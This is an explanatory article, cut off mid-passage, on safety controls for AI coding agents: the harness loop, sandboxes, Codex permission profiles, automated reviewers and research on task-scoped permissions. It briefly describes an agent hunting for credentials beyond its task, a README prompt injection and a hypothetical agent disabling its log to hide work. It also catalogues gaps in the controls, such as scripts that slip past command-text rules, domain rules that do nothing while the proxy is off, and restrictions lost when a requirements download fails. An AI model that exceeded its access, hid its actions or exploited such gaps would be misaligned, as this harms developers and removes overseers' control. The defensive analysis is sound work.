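# Permission profiles, sandboxes, automated review and security keys for AI coding agents

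## How a coding agent acts, and where it can be stopped

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by issuing tool calls, which are requests to read a file, edit code or run a command. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run on a developer's computer with access to the developer's files and accounts, so a bad tool call can delete work, leak a password or change a system that other people depend on.

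Four kinds of control limit that harm. Permission rules define what the agent may access. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit the files, processes and network connections available to whatever runs inside it. A reviewer, either a person or a second model, allows or refuses individual actions. Sign-in protection, such as a hardware security key, guards the account used to control the agent.

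### The agent loop

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, acts on that text, so the model cannot touch a file directly. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tools, sandboxes, memory and permission boundaries among the harness's parts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it for Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

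Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a small example. A user asks in one sentence for a fix to the failing tests in one file, and the model chooses every step after that. It first requests a run of the test suite, which shows three failures. It then requests the source file and the test file, an edit, and a second test run. When the tests pass, it writes a closing message.

The harness executes tool calls, so it can check each one before running it. A refusal does not end the session. The model receives the refusal in place of the tool's output, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A control therefore has to work against later attempts as well as the first.

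### Why a shell command carries so much access

Most of an agent's tools are narrow, but the shell tool accepts any command line the model writes. Operating systems attach access rights to accounts, so a command that the harness starts under the developer's account can do whatever the developer can do, and so can every program that the command starts. Even a request to run the tests carries this risk, because a test suite is code and can open the developer's private keys as easily as the project's source files. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs with the permissions of a real user when it has no sandbox. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code can run any command the user could run.

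The usual remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. This is hard to apply to a coding agent because nobody knows at the outset what the task will require. Wiesen considered AppContainer, an isolation feature built into Windows, but judged it unsuitable because it works best for applications that can declare their needs in advance, while a coding agent starts shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else the work turns out to need. Codex's default is a compromise that gives commands much less than full access, but more than they need to fix a test. They can read files almost anywhere, but can write only inside the workspace (the folder the agent is working in) and have no internet access unless the user grants it.

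### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the reasons for a dangerous action into four.

An agent is overeager when it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. This behaviour is hard to spot because it looks like ordinary problem-solving.

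An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might empty a database that the whole team uses, taking it for a private test copy.

Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody plants instructions in content the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. For example, the README of a downloaded project might include a line telling any AI system to send the project's passwords to an outside address.

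A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. An agent that switched off its command log to hide unrelated work would be an example.

Someone who sees only the action often cannot tell what caused it. The credential search in Anthropic's log could have come from any of the four causes. Anthropic's approach is to block dangerous actions whatever their cause, which has the advantage of not requiring a correct diagnosis of the model. However, the list of causes covers only cases where the person giving the orders is entitled to give them and means no harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds malicious or careless misuse by the user as a separate risk. An intruder in the user's account is another.

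### One task, four controls

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a web shop's code. The test checks delivery dates and fails for customers in other time zones. The agent proposes four steps. It would edit the source file that calculates the dates. It would install a package, a bundle of other people's code, that handles time zones. It would read a file of secrets containing the shop's database password, because a second test cannot connect to the database. Finally, it would push the change, sending it to the remote repository that holds the team's shared copy of the code.

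| Proposed step | Permission rule | Sandbox | Reviewer | Account sign-in, with the developer logged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source file | Can stop it, but normally allows it | Allows it, as the file is in the workspace | Can stop it if consulted | No effect |
| Install the package | Can stop it | Stops the download while the network is off | Can stop it | No effect |
| Read the secrets file | Stops the obvious ways of reading it | Stops it only if someone has marked the file unreadable | Can stop it if consulted | No effect |
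| Push to the remote repository | Can stop the usual form of the command | Stops it while the network is off | Can stop it | No effect |

The sign-in check can stop an attack only before the first step. If a stranger has stolen the developer's password but the account also requires a security key, the stranger cannot log in, and none of the four steps takes place. Once the developer has signed in, the key has no effect on what the agent does. The push uses a second account, at the service that hosts the repository. That service also checks a credential, but the developer's computer often stores one, and a command running under the developer's account can use it. Under least privilege, that credential could write only to this repository, which would limit a bad push to this repository.

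The edit is the agent's task, so a control that blocked it would make the agent useless. By default, Codex makes such edits without asking. Claude Code asks first in manual mode, but its automated reviewer doesn't review edits inside the project, because the developer can inspect them later through version control (the record of every change to the code). Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before changing it so that the developer can undo the edit, but there is no comparable way to reverse actions on remote systems.

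Three of the controls apply when the agent tries to install the package. A permission rule can be an allow rule, which is a stored instruction that lets a class of commands run without asking again, or it can require a question or forbid the command outright. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow permission can never override a broad ban. If the rules let the installation start, the sandbox still blocks the download until somebody opens the network to the package's source. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that package managers, test runners and the version-control program Git inherit the same boundaries, so the installer cannot write outside the workspace even after the download succeeds. Unlike the rules and the sandbox, a reviewer can judge whether the project has any use for the package. Claude Code's reviewer has a standing exception for packages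 that the project already lists among its requirements, but the exception does not cover a time-zone package that the agent picked by itself.

The default settings are weakest at protecting the secrets file. Sandboxes for coding agents restrict writing far more than reading, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that stored credentials are readable by default until the user denies access to them. The automated reviewer may not check the read either. Claude Code's reviewer skips plain file reads because they change nothing, though it does examine shell commands that hunt for credentials. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex consults its reviewer only about actions that already need approval, which excludes reads the sandbox permits. A developer who wants to prevent the read has to mark the file unreadable beforehand or keep it off the machine. OpenAI does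 the latter in its cloud version of Codex, where secrets are present during environment setup and the system removes them before the agent starts work.

The push can do harm that the developer cannot easily undo, because colleagues and automatic systems may act on the new code at once. A sandbox with the network off blocks the push. Codex's default sandbox stops the process earlier by making Git's records read-only, since the agent must write to them before it has anything to push. A reviewer can allow some pushes and block others. Claude Code's default policy allows a push to the branch the session is working on (a separate line of development) but blocks one that goes straight to the main branch or overwrites the project's history.

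### Enforced limits and judged limits

The sandbox and the reviewer may both block the push. The sandbox sets an enforced limit, in which the operating system blocks the push because the process has no network access. The reviewer's limit is a judged one, based on comparing the proposed command with what the developer asked for. An enforced limit applies to the running process, so it holds whatever command the model chose to run and, as Anthropic notes, even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

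Permission rules fall between the two. The harness applies them mechanically, and no instruction in the conversation can change them. But it checks them against the text of a command before the command runs, and a different command can have the same effect. A rule against reading the secrets file covers the agent's file tools and the common commands for displaying a file, but not a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic states this in its documentation and directs users to the sandbox for a limit that must hold.

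Enforced limits also have drawbacks. They cover only what passes through them. The Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers must supply their own safeguards. If the agent pushed its change through such a tool, the sandbox's network setting would not apply. Enforced limits can also be too coarse. Claude Code's built-in egress control, which limits the outside addresses a sandboxed program can send data to, filters by destination name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. If it is set to allow the hosting service so that the push can go through, it cannot distinguish the team's repository from a stranger's on the same service.

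Some limits appear to be enforced, but programs can bypass them. In an early Windows prototype, Wiesen blocked the network by changing settings that programs are expected to check before they connect. This stopped ordinary developer tools from connecting, but any program that ignored the settings still could. He called this protection advisory and replaced it with firewall rules.

Judgement can be wrong, but it can take into account what the developer wanted, which a sandbox has no access to. This is also a reason to have a separate reviewer judge the agent's actions. OpenAI argues that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and so tends to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

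### Miss rate and false-block rate

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it refuses. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 dangerous actions and 9,950 harmless ones. If it lets through 1 dangerous action and refuses 199 harmless ones, both rates are 2%.

Although those two figures sound equally good, about four in five of the reviewer's refusals were wrong. It refused 248 actions, of which 49 were dangerous and 199 were harmless. Any reviewer of this quality would produce the same result, because dangerous actions are rare. So many wrong refusals tempt people to make the reviewer more lenient, which lowers the false-block rate but, other things being equal, raises the miss rate. Human reviewers face a version of the same problem, called approval fatigue, in which they stop reading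 requests closely after seeing a long run of harmless ones.

The miss rate describes a single dangerous action, but a developer who uses an agent every day is exposed to many. If each dangerous action has a chance *m* of getting past the reviewer, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* gets past is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 2%, the probability is about 18% for 10 dangerous actions, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. So the invented reviewer, which catches about 98 of every 100 dangerous actions, will probably let at least one through over the 10,000 actions in the example.

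The independence assumption is doubtful, and the formula's result could be too high or too low. A reviewer with a blind spot for one kind of action may miss it every time, so misses cluster in the projects where that action occurs. An agent that tries another route after a refusal gives the reviewer more chances to err over a single dangerous step. The formula also gives every miss the same weight, whether the agent deletes a scratch file or the shop's customer records.

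A second layer reduces the risk if it doesn't fail in the same circumstances as the first. Two reviewers built on similar models may well miss the same problems. A sandbox fails for other reasons, mostly gaps in its coverage or mistakes in its settings, so adding one to a reviewer is better than adding a second reviewer. Anthropic argues for sandboxes on the grounds that nothing inside can leak credentials that never enter, whichever of the causes is at work. For the web shop, that suggests keeping the database password out of the agent's reach and leaving the reviewer to judge the package and the push, where the right answer depends on what the developer meant.

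## Permission profiles in OpenAI's Codex

Codex users can set their own enforced limits by writing a permission profile, a named set of rules for which files the agent's commands may read or write and which network destinations they may reach. OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026), the main guide to the feature, presents profiles as a way to give Codex enough access for the current task without giving it access to the whole machine. A profile for reviewing code might let commands read a project but not edit it, while a profile for fixing bugs might let them edit two folders and download from one site.

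A permission profile controls what a command can reach, while a separate setting, the approval policy, controls when Codex must stop and ask. Course slides from UT Austin treat these as two independent choices and describe permission profiles as the successor to `sandbox_mode`, an older setting with three fixed levels of access.

Permission profiles do not combine with the older `sandbox_mode` setting. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally follows that setting and ignores the user's chosen permission profile. Codex also has "config profiles", which OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes as separate files of settings. These are different from permission profiles, but a config profile that contains `sandbox_mode` overrides the chosen permission profile.

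### Built-in profiles and file rules

Codex comes with three permission profiles. Under `:read-only`, commands can read files but not change them. Under `:workspace`, they can also write inside the workspace and the system's temporary folders. `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox's restrictions, and OpenAI advises against it unless the user intends to give that much access.

Users who want something in between can write their own profile. Each file rule pairs a path with an access level. `read` lets commands open files and list folders, `write` also lets them create, change, rename and delete files, and `deny` blocks both reading and writing. If a profile has no file rules, Codex keeps file access restricted and shows a warning at startup.

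A path can be an ordinary location on the disk or one of a few placeholders. `:root` stands for the whole disk, and `:minimal` stands for the system files that common developer tools need to run. `:workspace_roots` stands for all the workspace folders, both those of the current session and any that the profile adds. Codex applies the rules under this placeholder inside each of these folders. If a profile adds a shared library to the workspace and makes `docs` read-only, the `docs` folders in both the library and the main project become read-only.

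Rules can also use patterns, such as `**/*.env`, which matches any file whose name ends in `.env`, at any depth. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these environment files, and their location varies between projects, so a pattern is more practical than a list of paths. Under the usual matching conventions, this pattern would miss a file named `.env.local`, which needs its own rule.

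On Linux and Windows, Codex looks for files that match a rule's pattern before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to limit how many folder levels it searches. The rule would apparently not cover a secret stored below that limit. OpenAI recommends patterns mainly for deny rules, because read and write patterns are less portable on those systems.

### Which rule wins

Two rules often match the same file. Codex resolves the conflict in this order:

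1. A rule for a more specific path beats a rule for a broader one, whatever access levels they carry.
2. If both rules target the same path, `deny` beats `write`, and `write` beats `read`.

The stricter rule therefore wins only when two rules are equally specific. If a profile denies access to the Documents folder but grants `write` on a `codex` folder inside it, commands can write in `codex` but cannot open anything else in Documents. Two rules could be equally specific if one used a folder's full path and the other used the same folder's path relative to the home directory.

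In a Codex profile, a narrow file rule can override a broad ban. Claude Code never allows this, so anyone who moves between the two could easily get it wrong. A Codex user can deny the whole disk and then reopen the few places a task needs. OpenAI's example of a profile confined to the workspace denies `:root`, reopens `:minimal` so that tools can still run, and leaves the workspace writable. The drawback is that users can't tell from a deny rule alone whether a file is safe, because a narrower rule elsewhere in the profile may have reopened it.

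### Network rules

A profile leaves network access off unless the user turns it on. Domain rules can then allow or deny particular hosts. A plain name such as `example.com` matches only that host. `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not the domain itself, and `**.example.com` matches both. A lone `*` allows every public host that no other rule denies.

For domains, unlike for files, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, even when the allow rule is more specific. A user can therefore allow a company's domains and deny its advertising server, but cannot deny the company's domains and allow one of them.

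Domain rules also depend on a proxy, a program that the commands' traffic passes through so that Codex can check each destination. Turning on the network does not start this proxy. According to the comments in OpenAI's *示例配置* (Chinese for "sample configuration") from September 2026, the `enabled` setting in a profile gives commands direct network access, and the domain rules take effect only if the user has also turned on a feature called `network_proxy`. Several example profiles in OpenAI's July guide set domain rules without turning on that feature. A developer who copied one of them with the feature off could have opened the whole network while expecting to open one or two sites.

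With the proxy in place, Codex also blocks addresses on the developer's own machine and private network unless the user allows them. These addresses often lead to databases and administration tools that accept connections from any program on the same machine or network. The block also guards against DNS rebinding, an attack in which an outside domain name resolves to an internal address. A similar list covers Unix sockets, channels that programs on the same machine use to communicate. OpenAI suggests allowing them sparingly, for tools such as Docker, which runs software in containers. That caution makes sense because a command that controls Docker may be able to start containers with more access than the profile grants.

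### Inheritance through "extends"

A profile can inherit from another profile and specify only the rules that differ. Its `extends` line names the parent, which can be `:read-only`, `:workspace` or a custom profile. Codex rejects `:danger-full-access` as a parent, as well as parents that do not exist and chains of profiles that form a loop.

OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile rather than starting from scratch, because the new profile keeps the built-in protections. Under `:workspace`, for instance, commands cannot write to the `.codex` or `.git` folders inside the workspace. `.codex` can hold Codex's settings for the project, and `.git` holds version history and sometimes scripts that Git runs automatically. An agent that could write to these folders might loosen the rules for a later session, or leave a script that runs with the developer's full access.

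The child profile can override what it inherits, including these protections, so inheritance does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. Codex also merges rules from different configuration files when they use the same profile name. In one of OpenAI's examples, an organization's file adds a server folder to a profile and a user's file adds a mobile app folder, so the active profile covers both. An auditor who read only the organization's file would not know about the mobile app folder.

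### Six requests against one profile

The profile below would suit the web shop from the earlier example if its code were in Python. It makes the workspace writable, denies access to environment files and allows connections to the two domains that Python's package installer normally downloads from.

```toml
default_permissions = "shop-edit"

[features]
network_proxy = true

[permissions.shop-edit]
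extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop-edit.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 5

[permissions.shop-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.shop-edit.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop-edit.network.domains]
"pypi.org" = "allow"
"files.pythonhosted.org" = "allow"
```

The agent's commands now make six requests.

1. *Edit `src/delivery.py`.* The inherited workspace rule grants write access, and no narrower rule matches the file. The edit succeeds.

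2. *Read `config/shop.env`.* The workspace rule grants access to everything in the project, but the environment-file pattern denies this file. The pattern is more specific, so the read fails. It fails for a test script that opens the file as well, because the script inherits the sandbox.

3. *Change `.codex/config.toml`.* The workspace rule would allow the change, but `:workspace` also has a narrower rule that makes `.codex` read-only. Commands can read the file and cannot alter it.

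4. *Read a private key in `~/.ssh`.* This folder is outside the workspace, so the environment-file pattern does not apply to it. The read succeeds, because `:workspace` restricts writing and leaves most of the disk readable. That is why OpenAI's workspace-only example has to deny `:root` explicitly. Adding `"~/.ssh" = "deny"` to the profile's file rules would protect the key.

5. *Download a package from `files.pythonhosted.org`.* The network is on, the host has an allow rule and no deny rule matches. The download succeeds, but the file rules still apply, so the installer can save the package in the workspace and cannot save it in a system folder.

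6. *Send a file to `test.pypi.org`.* The rule for `pypi.org` matches only that exact host. No allow rule matches its subdomain, so the proxy blocks the connection. If the developer had written `**.pypi.org`, the connection would have gone through.

The request for the private key is the one most likely to surprise the developer, who wrote the profile with secrets in mind but protected only one kind. The domain rules would limit where a command could send the key, but a command could still print it, and the harness would then add it to the conversation with the model.

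If a request is blocked, the agent can ask for permission to go beyond the sandbox under Codex's usual approval policy. A person or an automated reviewer then decides whether to allow it.

### What an administrator can fix

In a company, one person often sets the agent's limits and another uses it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (June 2026) distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session but Codex restores at the next launch. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user.

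Besides covering files and domains, requirements let an administrator fix the approval policy, choose whether a person or the automated reviewer handles requests, restrict web search to cached pages, disable browser use and limit which MCP servers Codex may use. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting outside tools to a model, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. Codex enables a server only if both its name and its command or web address match an approved entry.

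Administrators can also ban Codex from reading particular paths, and users cannot weaken the ban. According to OpenAI's June documentation, however, the ban on Windows applies to Codex's direct file tools but not to programs started from the shell, which give broader access to files.

Administrators can set an allowlist of profiles called `allowed_permission_profiles`. Once it exists, Codex denies every profile not on the list, including built-in profiles and any that OpenAI adds in future versions. A company that lists only `:read-only` and one profile of its own therefore bans `:danger-full-access` without having to name it. The allowlist also prevents a software update from introducing a broader option, but a useful new profile stays unavailable until an administrator adds it.

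*Codex Permission Profiles*, a forum notice about the beta, calls these allowlists "fail-closed", meaning that Codex blocks anything not explicitly allowed. The term is accurate for the lists, but not for the way Codex obtains cloud-managed requirements. When a user signs in with a business account, Codex looks for a valid saved copy of the company's requirements and, if it finds none, tries to download them. If the download fails, Codex continues without the cloud-managed requirements, so an outage at that point could remove a restriction that the administrator believed was in place.

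Companies can reduce this risk by also storing requirements on the machine, where they still apply if the cloud copy is missing. Codex reads cloud requirements first, then those from Apple's device-management system, then a local system file. Each later source fills in only the fields that earlier sources left empty. In the cloud, however, a user who belongs to two groups gets only the policy of the first matching group, so a rule that exists only in the other group's policy does not apply to that user.

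OpenAI tells administrators who are switching a whole company to profiles to remove the older sandbox settings before they deploy an allowlist. They can keep the older restriction on sandbox modes until every machine runs Codex 0.138.0 or later.

### Command rules

Some commands need more access than the sandbox allows, but widening a profile for one command would widen it for all of them. Codex therefore offers command rules, which match the opening words of a command and can allow it to run outside the sandbox without approval, require approval or forbid it. OpenAI recommends using rules for such exceptions rather than granting broader access.

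Users can write allow rules in their own configuration, but rules in an administrator's requirements can only prompt for approval or forbid a command. Codex merges the two sets and applies the strictest decision, so a user's allow rule cannot override an administrator's ban. In one of OpenAI's examples, an administrator forbids `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, and requires approval before the agent commits or pushes code with Git.

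Another example requires approval whenever a command starts a shell. Shells accept other commands as input, so the first words of the command show little about what will run. A ban on `rm`, like other rules that match text, does not cover a script that deletes files, so a file that must not be deleted is safer in a folder that the profile makes read-only.

### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the company's own settings. OpenAI requires Codex to stay in a sandbox and sends requests to cross the sandbox's boundary to Auto-review, an automated reviewer. Command rules let engineers' agents view pull requests (proposed code changes) and inspect Kubernetes (a system that runs software across many servers) outside the sandbox without approval.

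Inspection commands change nothing, but they can still reveal information, including any passwords stored in Kubernetes. How safe it is to allow them depends on what the agent's account can read.

OpenAI's network policy lets Codex reach expected sites freely, blocks some sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published excerpt allows Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's own subdomains, and blocks a site where anyone can post text. Requiring approval for unfamiliar sites is more flexible than a plain allowlist, because a developer who needs a new source does not have to wait for someone to edit the policy. However, those sites still require the judgement that an enforced limit was supposed to avoid.

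Other parts of the configuration are more permissive. OpenAI adds the entire `~/development` folder to the places Codex can write, so an agent working on one project can alter others stored there. It also lets Codex reach services on the developer's own machine, which permission profiles block by default. Both choices make sense for engineers who work across several projects and test software locally. They also show that OpenAI accepted wider access than a single task needs in return for fewer interruptions.

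These published settings use the older sandbox modes. OpenAI's account therefore provides some information about how the company combines sandboxing with approvals and network policy, but no evidence about how well permission profiles work.

Codex can export logs of the user's prompts, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls and each connection that the network proxy allowed or blocked. These logs can help show why a program started or a file changed, whereas ordinary security software can record the event but not easily the reason for it. Codex exports the logs using OpenTelemetry, a common format, so a company can collect them alongside its other security logs.

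When security software at OpenAI flags an unusual action by Codex, an AI triage agent reads these logs and compares the action with the original request. It then assesses whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something that needs escalation, and the security team reviews the assessment. This cannot undo a harmful action, but it can reveal that a rule was too loose. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often its network controls block or prompt, and to adjust the rollout.

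Logging prompts creates a privacy risk because they can contain confidential code or personal information. OpenAI records the full text of prompts internally, but advises other companies to leave that option off unless their policy explicitly allows them to store prompts.

### What a profile does not govern

A permission profile applies to commands that run in Codex's local sandbox. Separate controls cover app connectors (which link Codex to outside services), MCP servers, the browser, the feature that lets the model operate a computer's screen, and the cloud version of Codex. So a company that deploys strict profiles still has to decide which connectors and MCP servers to permit.

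If a command fails inside the sandbox and a person or reviewer approves a request to run it outside, the profile no longer limits the command. Protection then depends on whether the approver understood the request.

Domain rules control where traffic can go, but they don't ensure that the destination is safe. In the web shop profile, the installer can download any package from the allowed sites, including one that an attacker has uploaded. The file rules should be tight even when every allowed site looks reputable, because they limit what the package's code can do while it runs inside the sandbox.

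OpenAI also warns about files that the agent writes and somebody later runs outside the sandbox. For example, the profile lets the agent edit the web shop's build script because the script is in the workspace. If the developer then runs the script from an ordinary terminal, it has full access to the developer's account. Package installation scripts and shell startup files carry the same risk. Preventing this entirely would mean making those files read-only, which is awkward when the task is to change the build. Otherwise, the developer has to review the edits before running anything.

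### When the operating system cannot enforce a rule

Codex uses a different sandbox on each operating system, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and these do not all support the same rules. Profiles that make a folder writable but protect something inside it are difficult to enforce. Windows has a stronger sandbox mode and a weaker fallback that cannot enforce every protection of this kind. Some Linux containers lack features that the stronger protections need.

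Codex refuses to run a command if the available sandbox cannot enforce the selected rules. If it ran the command anyway, a developer who had denied access to environment files would wrongly believe that the command could not read them. After a refusal, the developer can simplify the profile or move to a system that supports it. For Windows users, OpenAI suggests WSL, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

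A developer whose ordinary commands keep getting blocked may switch to `:danger-full-access` to finish the job, and would then have less protection than a simpler profile would have given. An administrator can prevent this by leaving the full-access profile off the allowlist.

Codex does not follow this principle everywhere. If a profile turns the network on and the proxy feature is off, commands get direct access and the domain rules have no effect. A developer who relies on domain rules should check that commands cannot reach a site outside the list.

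### The beta and the missing data

OpenAI marked permission profiles as a beta feature in July 2026 and warned that they might change. It had already replaced the value `"none"`, used in an earlier version of its sandbox guide, with `"deny"`, so instructions from a few months before may no longer match the software.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's sample configuration still listed the same three built-in profiles and the same kinds of file and network rules. OpenAI's user guide of that date, *权限* (Chinese for "permissions"), described simpler modes that most people choose from a menu, including one that asks for approval and one that grants full access. It still directed readers to permission profiles for technical details. Neither document said the beta had ended.

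In these guides and its May account, OpenAI does not report how many harmful actions profiles stopped, how much legitimate work they blocked or how often users gave up and chose full access. The company could work out part of this from its logs, which record approval decisions and blocked connections, but it has published no totals.

Useful data would need to show both whether each sandbox enforces the rules as OpenAI documents them and whether people write profiles that protect what they want protected. Outside researchers could test enforcement by running the same requests on each operating system. Failures seem more likely in the profiles, because a sandbox can enforce every line of the web shop profile correctly and still leave the developer's private key readable.

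## Research systems that grant permissions for one task

A standing permission profile has to cover every task the developer might give the agent, so it usually allows more than any one task needs. The web shop profile, for example, allows access to the package sites even when the task is to correct a comment. Researchers have tried two ways of fitting permissions to the task. One is to predict from the task description which permissions the agent will need and withhold the rest. The other is to give the agent few permissions at the start, grant more when the work requires them, and revoke the additions afterwards.

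Agents commonly have more access than they need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) and confirmed that 6,590 of them, about one in ten, went beyond what the user's task needed. The excess is easy to overlook because, as *Ajar* (2026) points out, an unused permission leaves no trace in the logs of normal runs.

### Predicting permissions from the task description

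Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system that chooses an office agent's credentials before the agent starts work. There are 15 possible permissions, such as reading the company database or sending external email. The system grants one only if it passes three checks:

- The agent's department must be entitled to it. Noyan calls this limit the role ceiling.
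- A classifier that reads the task description must predict that the task needs it.
- It must not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading the database and sending web requests.

The agent takes no part in the decision, so a compromised agent cannot argue for more access.

The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which Noyan trained to output a probability for each permission. The system compares each probability with a threshold that depends on the permission's risk. The recommended thresholds are 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for low-risk ones. A probability of 0.7 would therefore let the agent read the internal wiki, but not the database.

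The training data come from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). A language model wrote 600 requests that employees of a fictional software company might make, without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it required. Separating the steps made the requests less likely to contain clues to their labels.

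To check the labels, one expert relabelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.917. The expert then reviewed the 20 disagreements using the model's justifications, agreed with the model in 10, kept the original human label in 8 and left 2 unresolved. This raised kappa to 0.967.

Noyan's evaluation cites the higher figure as the result of independent re-annotation, but only the lower one is. Even with a kappa of 0.917, the expert and the model differed on at least one permission for about a third of the 60 requests.

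### What each kind of error costs

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with a simple word-frequency method and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which he gave six worked examples.

| Classifier | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks lacking a needed permission | Average excess risk per task |
|---|---|---|---|
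| Word-frequency method | 33% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.63 |

The last column adds three points for each unneeded high-risk permission, two for a medium-risk one and one for a low-risk one.

Over-granting does no harm while the agent behaves well, but an attacker who takes control of the agent could use the extra credential. Under-granting makes the task fail or forces the agent to ask a person for more access. With RoBERTa-large, someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day could expect about two such interruptions.

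Noyan favors under-granting high-risk permissions because it gives an attacker nothing to use. That is reasonable for a single task, but frequent requests for missing permissions cause approval fatigue, which the excess-risk score does not measure.

Stricter thresholds reduce excess risk but leave more tasks without a permission they need. A threshold of 0.8 for every permission cut RoBERTa-large's excess risk to 0.42, but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. The loosest setting lowered that share to 16% and raised excess risk to 0.97.

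Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both. Claude Haiku came closest to the first, with 10% of tasks lacking a needed permission, but its precision in that setting was only 0.70.

Noyan argues that the permissions themselves are now a bigger problem than the classifier. Database access accounted for 34% of the excess risk in the recommended setting, partly because a single permission covers both harmless and sensitive records, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. Splitting that permission would help with over-granting, but missing permissions were spread almost evenly across 12 of the 15, so no single change would fix them.

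In the evaluation, the role ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted access that came with granting all 15 permissions for every task. The ceiling alone removed 27.9%. This measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. In the setting that produced the 84.4% figure, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

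The ban on dangerous combinations added nothing to this result, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested the ban without the classifier, to simulate an attacker bypassing the classifier. The ban alone removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted access in three departments, but blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 tasks it blocked, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore recommends blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use it after using the first, but has not tested this.

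The tests used only legitimate requests, so they measured how much access the system removed but not how many attacks it would stop. An attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant permissions the task doesn't need, up to the role ceiling. Noyan also describes an observe-only mode, which logs any use of a permission that the system would have withheld. This prevents tasks from failing because a permission was withheld, but the agent keeps all the access its role allows.

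A more basic limit of prediction is that a task can change as the agent works. In Noyan's example, an agent investigating an alert seems to need only the issue tracker. After reading the ticket, it finds that it must also inspect a repository and run code to reproduce a bug. Coding agents constantly face this situation, as with the web shop's time-zone package.

### Lending access for part of a task

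*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that lets a coding agent gain access during a task and lose it before the task ends. PORTICO sits between the model and its tools. It works from a contract that lists the resources available at the start, the extra resources the model may request, the events that end each temporary grant, and the actions that are always forbidden. The model can request access under an existing rule but cannot add rules.

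In the main example, a developer asks the agent to add an optional timeout to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`.

1. *Start.* The agent can edit the API file and run its tests. It has no access to the serialization file, although the contract says that it may request it.

2. *An unsupported request.* The agent tries to read a note about packaging. PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.

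3. *Grant.* The agent requests access to the serialization file. PORTICO finds a matching rule and creates a handle, which is a reference that works only for that file, that kind of access and that period. The request does not open the file. It only makes the handle available for the model's next step.

4. *Use.* The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.

5. *Closure.* PORTICO runs the relevant tests and they pass. This event ends the loan, so PORTICO removes the handle before it considers another request from the model.

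6. *Attempted reuse.* The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

Further edits to the serialization file would require a new grant, prompted by a trusted event such as a person's approval or a new phase of the workflow. The model cannot extend or end a loan by making claims about whether the work is finished.

Withdrawing a handle does not erase what the model has read. If the serialization file had contained a password, it would still be in the conversation after closure. PORTICO can stop another read or write, but it needs a separate limit on outgoing data to keep the password from leaving.

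### What the PORTICO tests measured

Santos-Grueiro used four test suites. Suite A has 17 scenarios in which forbidden resources are easy to reach. Suite B has 37 coding tasks, many of which need resources beyond the starting set. Suite C has 14 legitimate coding tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading material. Suite D applies 14 contracts to fixed copies of real Python projects, including Flask and Requests.

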